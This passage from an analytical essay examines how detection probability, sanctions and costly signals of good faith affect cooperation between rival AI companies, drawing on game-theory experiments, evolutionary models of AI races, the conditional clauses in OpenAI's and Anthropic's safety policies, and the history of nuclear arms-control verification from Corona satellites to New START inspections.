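The false-alarm formula explains the middle column. With these payoffs and no false alarms, q would need to be only 3.7 percent. At a noise level of 5.7, the best rule is to punish permanently when the number falls below a certain threshold. This rule detects a defection 19 percent of the time but also triggers punishment by mistake in 12 percent of periods, so the players lose about half the gains from cooperation. At a noise level of 14.1, no threshold can deter cheating, because a low number is at most 1.22 times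 as likely after a defection as after mutual cooperation, and the ratio would have to exceed 1.33.

As the theory predicts, players earned less with each increase in noise. They also seem to have learned which situation they were in. By the last match, 85 percent began by cooperating in the three groups where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 41 percent in the others. The theory was less accurate about the amount of cooperation, since players cooperated less than in the best equilibrium when noise was low and more when it was high. Aoyagi and Fréchette had chosen payoffs that encourage cooperation, and they think this is why even players who kept changing partners cooperated so often. In most groups, the rule that best fitted the players' choices was to cooperate if the latest number was high enough and defect otherwise, so a single high number could end a punishment.

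In another experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*) had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer reversed each choice with a known probability, usually one in eight. Players saw their partner's final move but not the intended one. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. When the gain was 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32 percent of the time. When the gain was larger, they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time.

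Errors made people more tolerant. When the benefit was 8, players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 66 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in a group without errors. They resumed cooperation after punishing in 32 percent of the rounds where they could have, compared with 19 percent without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues also simulated how each strategy would have scored against the mix of strategies that players seemed to be using. More tolerant strategies scored higher, with tit-for-two-tats earning 29.7 points per match, tit-for-tat 29.0, permanent punishment after one defection 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. With the smallest benefit, however, constant defection earned the most.

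FORRT's atlas of replications lists one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) also found that people use more lenient strategies when monitoring is imperfect.

Rivals in a real race may have to be less tolerant of defection. A player who defects every other round can exploit tit-for-two-tats, and in the simulations, a strategy that defected first and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used it when the benefit was 8, but a company with a fortune at stake and months to plan might well do so. Laboratory players also start each round level, whereas a company that skips safety tests keeps the lead it gains before its rival responds.

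### What happens after detection

The calculations so far assume that a company that catches another cheating will respond. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé objected that debates about disarmament concentrated on how to detect violations and neglected what would happen afterwards. He argued that only the political and military consequences of a detected violation determine whether the violator gains in the end (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

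His point can be added to the formula. If the injured side responds to a detected violation with probability r, the chance of punishment is q × r, which must be at least 0.11 in the example where δ is 0.9. If the injured side responds a quarter of the time, q must be at least 0.44. If it responds less than one time in nine, even perfect detection is not enough to deter cheating.

The size of the response matters too. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Iklé (1960) considered how world opinion and the injured country's own political reaction might hurt a violator, then distinguished military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement from measures that go further. The formula covers only the first kind, a return to mutual defection, which ends the agreement but leaves the violator with the head start it gained by cheating. If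 the response instead cuts the violator's payoff to 0 in every later period, the required detection probability falls from 0.11 to 0.07.

A threat also has to be believable. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to a defector, which makes the threat of punishment seem credible. But once punishment begins, each side gets 1 per period instead of 3, so both would gain by ending it and cooperating again. A cheat that expects to negotiate its way back into the agreement has little reason to fear punishment. AI companies face the further difficulty that the obvious punishment is to resume racing, which brings back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) still described how to respond to a detected violation as the fundamental question about compliance with arms control, forty years after Iklé raised it.

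### Sanctions in evolutionary models of AI races

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues have studied detection and punishment with evolutionary game theory. Their simulated developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more and occasionally try another at random, rather than calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the basic model, in which two developers need a certain number of rounds of work to win a large prize and share a market worth 4 per round until then. A careful developer pays a safety cost of 1 per round. A careless one pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains.

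The model represents monitoring as a chance, in each round, that others discover a developer's carelessness. A developer who is caught earns nothing in that round but keeps its technical progress, so it can still win. In a short race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, the prize is worth 100 per round and the whole market only 4, so detection makes almost no difference. Careless developers take over unless the risk of a setback exceeds 78 percent, although developers as a group would do better with care once it exceeds 33 percent. Adding developers who start carefully and then copy their rival doesn't change this.

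In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so earnings along the way decide the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the full payoffs, which imply that if nobody ever finds out about careless work, careful developers have the edge only when the risk of a setback exceeds 64 percent. If others find out 20 percent of the time, the threshold drops to 46 percent, and if they find out more than about 49 percent of the time, careful developers have the edge at any level of risk. In a short race, as in the repeated game with a low δ, the penalty for a detected violation is too small to matter beside the prize.

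Later models add heavier sanctions. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, an earlier paper by the group, let developers punish any careless rival. In the short race, this could suppress risk-taking even when the danger was low and developers as a group would have gained from speed. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets each pair of developers decide whether to promise to be careful. The promise binds only if both make it, and only those who break it are punished.

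In a short race, combining safety promises with punishment for breaking them does better than punishment alone. At low risk, most developers work fast and openly refuse to promise. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish partners who break theirs. Developers who use this strategy are careless with anyone who refuses to promise, so those who refuse can't take advantage of their care. At high risk, developers are careful without any promise.

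The results depend on how much punishing slows the punisher. In the favourable case, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher ends up ahead. If punishing slows the punisher by a full unit, the punisher stops, and some developers who promise and then cheat survive. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution does the punishing, though a sanction half as strong works less well where developers most need it.

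All of these results assume that the punisher always knows whether its partner kept the promise in earlier rounds. The model includes no missed violations or false alarms. If the institution noticed only half of all violations, a full-strength sanction would on average slow a cheat about as much as the half-strength one. The commitment model therefore shows what sanctions could do if monitoring were already reliable. It also doesn't specify how anyone could slow a rival's research by two thirds, though Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation. They expect legal contracts to make promises binding.

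Regulators may not need to monitor every developer equally. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that careless work is less common when a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole field by focusing on a few well-chosen developers.

Human players fit the evolutionary predictions only loosely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, with a maximum risk of a setback of 10, 60 or 90 percent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that an evolutionary model of such a race predicts unsafe play 99.2 percent of the time at low risk, 98.0 percent at medium risk and 1.9 percent at high risk. The participants' rate of unsafe play didn't drop like this, and it didn't differ significantly between the 60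 and 90 percent groups. *Falling Behind* gets its best fit by assuming that players respond only weakly to payoffs and often act at random.

The same experiment found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after seeing their rival do so. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, done after the preregistered predictions had failed, so it needs confirmation. Deterrence relies on this kind of response, since a potential cheat has to expect its rival to retaliate. But one visible violation, even an accidental one, can then set off others.

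## Signals of good faith and reciprocal restraint

Rivals that distrust each other seldom grant the access that monitoring requires. But each side can still see some of the steps the other takes voluntarily, and some of those steps reveal intentions. A trustworthy rival is one that prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other side. A step should raise trust only if a trustworthy rival is more likely to take it than an exploitative one.

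Suppose a company gives its rival an even chance of being trustworthy. The rival then delays a product to finish its safety tests, which 90 percent of trustworthy rivals and 30 percent of exploitative ones would do. By Bayes' rule, trust rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

which is above the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game. If the rival only promises to be careful, and 90 percent of trustworthy rivals and 80 percent of exploitative ones would make that promise, trust rises to just 0.53.

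| | Trustworthy rivals who would do it | Exploitative rivals who would do it | Trust if the rival does it | Trust if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly step | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Cheap promise | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Refusing to make even an easy promise lowers trust much more than making it raises trust, so rivals have good reason to make promises that prove very little. Even trust of 0.75 may not justify restraint, since a trustworthy rival can still race out of fear. At that level of trust, if exploitative rivals always race, restraint is worthwhile only if a trustworthy rival would hold back at least 89 percent of the time.

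### Why the step must cost an exploiter more

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Making a sacrifice isn't enough to show good faith, because an exploiter often has more to gain from seeming trustworthy.

The two payoff tables used earlier show why a signal of good faith has to set an exploitative company back more than a trustworthy one. Suppose a rival will race unless a company wins its confidence. A trustworthy company, with the assurance-game payoffs, gains 2 by winning it, since it moves from mutual racing (2) to mutual restraint (4). An exploitative company, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, gains 4, since it moves from mutual racing (1) to racing against a restrained rival (5). If the signal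 sets both back equally, as a large donation to safety research might, a donation big enough to deter the exploitative company also deters the trustworthy one. A signal that works usually takes away something that only an exploiter badly wants. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops and the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have lost much more by this than one with no such plan.

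Companies can signal good faith by holding back if they compete for part of the stakes in a first round and the rest in a second. Trustworthy companies hold back in the first round and exploitative ones race. In the second round, a trustworthy company holds back only if both companies did so in the first. This pattern is stable only if neither kind of company would gain by behaving like the other.

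- A trustworthy company gets 4t + 2(1 − t)(1 − a) by holding back first and t(2 + a) + 2(1 − t) by racing. It holds back if a ≤ 2t/(2 − t).
- An exploitative company gets 1 + 4at by racing from the start. If it holds back first and races afterwards, it gets t(5 − 2a) + (1 − t)(1 − a). It races from the start if a ≥ 4t/(5t + 1).

When t is 0.5, the first round must carry between 57 and 67 percent of the stakes. If it carries less, an exploiter will hold back to win more later, and if it carries more, a trustworthy company won't risk holding back. When t is below 3/7 (about 43 percent), no size of first round meets both conditions. When t is above two thirds, trustworthy companies can hold back from the start without any test.

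Scholars of international relations disagree about how often states can find such a step. Offensive realists argue that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two benign states end up competing (Yoder and Haynes 2020). Others hold that a benign state can always find a signal costly enough to be believed but not too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes found strong support for Kydd's model in laboratory tests. In the example above, the second view is right only when trust starts above 43 percent, and different payoffs would change that figure.

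### Graduated reciprocation

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed building trust through a series of steps he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond in whatever way it likes. It then carries out the concession on schedule, whatever the reply, and makes it easy to check. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be bigger. If the other side takes advantage, the first responds just firmly enough to restore the balance and later tries again. No step may leave the first side open to attack.

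Keeping concessions small limits the damage from mistakes, but it also weakens the signal, because a patient rival can match every small concession and then defect when the stakes are high. Going first may also do diplomatic harm. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that a government that looks too eager for arms control may convince its adversary that it will give ground in other disputes to get it.

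Soon after he took office, Gorbachev unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear tests. The moratorium began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he offered to continue it if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, that American weapons still needed testing, and that nobody could reliably verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

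The argument about the earlier tests was reasonable. A state that has just finished testing loses little by pausing, whatever its intentions, so the first months of the moratorium were little better than a promise as evidence of good faith. By the second year the pause was a greater sacrifice for the Soviet Union, but American officials had very little trust to begin with. According to Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, they saw aggressive, untrustworthy Communist leaders with nuclear weapons as the basic source of danger. For an official who started with trust of 0.1, even the step in the table above that involves a real sacrifice would have raised it only to 0.25. Gallagher also describes an earlier claim by American critics that the Soviet Union used arms control to "lull" the West. If exploiters make concessions as readily as anyone else, no concession can count as evidence of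 good faith.

Gorbachev also departed from Osgood's advice by asking for a specific response, which the United States didn't want to give. The moratorium still had some effect on verification. In 1986 the Soviet Union let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went much better. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle rather than against distant cities and missile bases, from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but the American cuts didn't depend on its answer. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced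 similar cuts on 5 October, and in January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended them. The two sides signed no treaty and arranged no inspections.

The American cuts covered roughly 1,300 artillery shells, 850 warheads for Lance missiles and 500 weapons at sea. The Soviet cuts were much larger, but their exact size is uncertain because estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from about 13,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior American arms control official, said that Russia had not fully kept its promises on ground-launched weapons. Russia answered that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. Neither side could settle the dispute because they had never exchanged figures that inspectors could check. More recent American estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 Russian tactical warheads suggest that most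 of the cuts took place.

Osgood's method does not deserve all the credit for this. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so short-range weapons in Central Europe had lost most of their purpose, and an attempted coup in Moscow that August had made both governments worry about who controlled the Soviet ones. Each side wanted to get rid of its own weapons and gained when the other did the same. The episode is better evidence that unilateral steps can be quick when both sides already prefer restraint. Gallagher reports that many supporters of arms control decided in the 1990s that voluntary measures could reduce nuclear dangers faster than treaties that took years to negotiate and ratify. Gorbachev's reply of 5 October also included a new one-year moratorium on nuclear tests. This time the United States stopped testing within a year, after Congress voted for its own moratorium.

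### Conditional promises by AI companies

AI companies sometimes match each other's signals of good faith. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive promised to follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators. The companies' written safety policies also make some of their restraint depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm through biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for one of these dangerous capabilities if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective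 than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no separate conditions for doing so. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

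Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. But according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor. The second version, in 2024, extended this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

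In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied pledge to pause. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company keeps some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but now presents stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' positions would change what Anthropic does. It uses "highly capable" to describe a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields.

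| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
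| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, available to Anthropic at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic kept this appendix in the July 2026 version. Williams and Freund note that the February revision reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax. It now begins with a lower level and adds stricter safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. Two companies with the old rule would both stay careful until one lapsed, much as two tit-for-tat players do. Two companies that each wait for evidence of the other's care may wait forever. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic still has its unconditional safeguards.

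### Realistic reciprocity or a way for lapses to spread?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. It says that if one company stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The repeated games support part of this argument, since a company that holds back regardless of what its rivals do gives them no reason to hold back themselves.

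Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but later came round to it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. It could have invoked the old escape clause instead, but it would then have had an incentive to understate its own contribution to the danger. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. Even if it is conditional, such a statement can be better evidence of a company's intentions than an absolute promise the company expects to break.

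However, a conditional promise allows one company's lapse to affect everyone. OpenAI's third condition limits this by requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it is responding to, but that requires little if the rival has almost none. The first condition can also fail when several companies apply it separately. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 10 percent chance of severe harm, and each of four other companies would add an independent 2 percent by relaxing its safeguards. Each might decide that its own 2 percent isn't meaningful, but together they would raise the total to 17 percent.

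A mistaken belief in a lapse can do the same damage. Suppose five companies each watch the other four, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a given rival has dropped its safeguards. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among the 20 judgements is 33 percent a year. If a company relaxes its own safeguards because of such an error, the others then have a real lapse to respond to. Reducing the error rate to 0.2 percent lowers the yearly chance to 4 percent, so the demand for rigorous confirmation is probably the most valuable part of OpenAI's clause.

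A condition that depends on competitors' conduct is also hard to satisfy. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic concedes in its appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies. The second is especially demanding because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four will is only 41 percent.

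Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new risk reports and public safety goals. They thought Anthropic had given up a useful signal as well. A pause would have shown credibly that the company considered the risks serious, and a report that calls the risks unacceptable while justifying a release would not have the same effect.

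### Pauses that rivals can't see

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a real competitive cost. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. That makes it better evidence of good faith, since a company that stops after an accident may only be protecting itself.

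A rival would also need to know that the delay happened. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security work is finished. A delay that a rival can't observe reassures it about as much as a promise would. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk even though no rival can inspect the training schedule.

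According to the blog, the delay also probably didn't cost much. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, and its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. If investors reward a pause, an exploitative company has reason to announce one too.

80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that also publishes on AI risk, argues that a month's pause now puts an AI company about a month behind, but that the same pause could put it several months behind once a rival's AI systems do all the research. A pause at that point would be a stronger signal of good faith, but fewer companies could accept falling that far behind.

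### When leaders and owners change

A company's good faith may not outlast the people who run it. Suppose a signal has raised a rival's trust from 0.5 to 0.75, but each year there is a 20 percent chance that new leaders or owners take over. If the rival knows nothing about them, its trust returns to 0.5. Expected trust then falls to 0.70 after one year and 0.66 after two, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so the company has to keep showing good faith to remain trusted.

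Anthropic's revision shows how this can happen without a change of chief executive. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, was not at the company when it made the earlier commitments. The company has also acquired public shareholders since then. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years, four of them after the February rewrite. It promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a rival relying on the old one may get no warning.

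Some acts of restraint survive a change of leadership better than others. Gorbachev lost office less than three months after making his October 1991 pledges, and Yeltsin could have abandoned them. But any warhead that Russia had already dismantled would have taken time and money to replace, whereas an AI company can restart a paused training run the next day. A law would be harder for new managers to undo and would bind competitors too. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes the problem is one of collective action, it should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation.

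## Declarations, inspections and satellites in nuclear arms control

In the late 1950s the United States planned its nuclear forces without knowing how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned them out like sausages. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies warned that he might have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

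Photographs from Corona, a secret series of satellites, disproved the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. The satellites dropped their film in capsules for aircraft to catch over the Pacific. The first capsule recovered with film, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than four years of U-2 spy plane flights. In June 1961 US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers, and the Air Force argued for a higher number. By September, after more Corona film and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true figure was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

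The United States kept building missiles nonetheless, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that he had prepared for the force the Soviet Union could build rather than the one it had, and that better information about Soviet plans would have made so large an arsenal unnecessary. Domestic political pressure also encouraged the build-up, since the Air Force had asked for two or three times as many missiles as it got.

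Satellite photographs could correct a mistake about present strength, but they couldn't show what the Soviet Union would build over the next five years, and they gave neither side a reason to stop. Making the findings public even did some harm. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy announced that the United States had the larger force, and Khrushchev learned that his bluff had failed. A year later he sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to close the real gap quickly. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

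### What satellites could verify

In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. He said he was under pressure to build missile defences and more offensive missiles, that Moscow would then feel compelled to do the same, and that both would pay enormous sums for little extra security. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the first agreements to limit long-range nuclear weapons to this letter.

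Earlier talks had often broken down over inspection, because American governments wanted to send inspectors and Soviet governments regarded them as spies. Satellites avoided this dispute because a state could use them without needing permission to enter its rival's territory. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, seismometers, radars and other equipment for watching rivals from outside.

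The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because satellites could count them. A silo takes many months to dig and can't be moved.

Both agreements relied solely on national technical means and protected them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded verification. Blinding a satellite or covering a missile field would therefore itself break the agreement, and the rival wouldn't have to prove what was under the cover. The concealment rule exempted existing construction practices, so new missiles could still leave an enclosed factory unseen. A joint commission handled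 complaints in private. When the Soviet Union objected that shelters over American silos hid the work inside, the United States answered that the shelters kept out the weather, but it later changed how it used them.

The system's hardest test came in 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one deep inland could help to guide a missile defence. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation only in 1989, then dismantled the radar. Satellites had been enough to detect the violation, but correcting it took six years and a change of Soviet leadership, the kind of difficulty Iklé anticipated when he asked what follows detection.

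Satellites also can't see inside a missile. By the mid-1970s both countries were putting several warheads on one missile, and a photograph of a silo looks the same whether the missile in it carries one warhead or ten. Analysts could use flight tests to work out the most warheads a type of missile might carry, but not how many a particular missile did carry. Satellites still have this limitation. In the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), a group of American, Russian and German experts judged that each side could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers from outside with fairly high confidence, but would grow less sure about warheads the longer it went without inspections.

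### Inspectors on the ground

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also let inspectors into both sides' missile bases for the first time. Each government listed its missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. By June 1991 they had watched the destruction of 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, and for ten years after that they could return to listed sites at short notice.

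A complete ban is easier to verify than a limit because finding a single banned missile anywhere proves a violation. But the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, kept making a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked every vehicle leaving with cargo large enough to be an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

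These inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, although the ban had no end date. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and left the treaty in 2019. Perkovich agrees that Russia cheated. The inspectors might not have caught the violation even if they had stayed, because they could visit only listed sites and former sites, and a state can develop a new missile elsewhere.

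START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was in force from 1994 to 2009 and extended inspection to long-range weapons. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, however many each missile actually carried. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, inspectors could check only that a missile carried no more than the number for its type. The resulting upper bound was often very loose. In July 2009, the United States was counted as having more than 5,900 deployed warheads under the START I rules, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200.

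### A New START inspection, step by step

The New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, where "deployed" roughly means mounted and ready for use. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800. Inspectors checked the number of warheads on a missile during what the treaty called a Type One inspection.

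1. **Data exchange.** Every six months each side told the other how many weapons of each type it had and where they were. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Between updates, each side reported changes, including 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.
2. **Short notice.** The inspecting side announced a visit as little as 32 hours before its team landed.
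3. **Choice of site.** The team named the base it wanted to see only after it had arrived in the country. The host then had to stop moving missiles in and out of that base.
4. **Choice of missile.** At the base, the host declared the number of re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile present. (A re-entry vehicle is the cone that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere.) The team then picked one missile.
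5. **Count.** The host opened the front of the missile, having put covers over the re-entry vehicles to hide their design. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declaration. If the host said that one of them wasn't nuclear, they could check it with a radiation detector.

Under New START, the host had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open, so a single mismatch would prove the declaration false. Under START I, by contrast, a missile carrying two more warheads than usual might still have been within the number for its type. The risk of discovery can deter a government from making false declarations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

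### How much ten inspections can find

Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year, so it saw inside at most ten missiles from a force of several hundred. If 10 percent of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, inspectors choosing ten at random would still have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year. Each choice has a 0.9 chance of landing on a missile that complies, so all ten do with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Over two years, the chance of finding a violation rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent.

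| Share of missiles overloaded | Found within one year | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 25% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

The calculation assumes that inspectors are equally likely to pick any missile, that one choice doesn't affect the next, and that the share of overloaded missiles stays constant. It also assumes that inspectors never miscount and that the host can't unload a missile once they have picked it.

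Real inspections differed from this in several ways. Teams chose a base before they chose a missile. If all the overloaded missiles were at one of ten equal bases, a team that visited every base once would be certain to find one, while a team that picked a base at random each time would again have a 65 percent chance. Inspectors at a submarine base could examine only the missiles in port, so a cheat could keep its overloaded ones at sea for months. But inspectors could also use satellite pictures or intercepted messages to decide where to look, instead of choosing at random.

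In March 2022 Russia declared 526 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,474 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. To exceed the limit of 1,550 warheads, it would have needed 77 more, which it could have fitted two at a time on 39 missiles, a little under a tenth of its force. The inspections were thus reasonably good at finding the smallest violation of this kind within a year or two. They would probably have missed a few extra warheads on a handful of missiles, but those would have made little military difference.

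Clean inspections also build confidence in a rival's conduct, which is different from trust. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has overloaded a tenth of its missiles. If ten random checks in a year find nothing, the chance falls to 8 percent by Bayes' rule, and a second clean year lowers it to 3 percent.

### The record from 2011 to 2020

Besides its ten Type One inspections, each side could make eight Type Two inspections a year, mostly at places that held weapons not ready for use. Each side made all 18 inspections in the first year, often within days of the other. Rose Gottemoeller, the American official in charge, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one a day or so later. The two countries also exchanged about 1,800 notifications that year, many about routine events such as a heavy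 bomber spending more than 24 hours abroad.

By the State Department's count, the United States and Russia had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023. Full quotas in each of the first nine years would add up to 324 inspections, leaving only four for early 2020. Inspections therefore apparently stayed at or near the maximum allowed for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, while relations between the two governments steadily worsened. Both countries also declared that they had met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

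Inspections didn't settle every dispute. *The New START Treaty* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats Moscow's complaint that the United States met the limits only by wrongly excluding 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers that it had converted to remove them from the count. Nobody disputed that the launchers and bombers existed, but Russia didn't accept that the conversions were good enough to exempt them.

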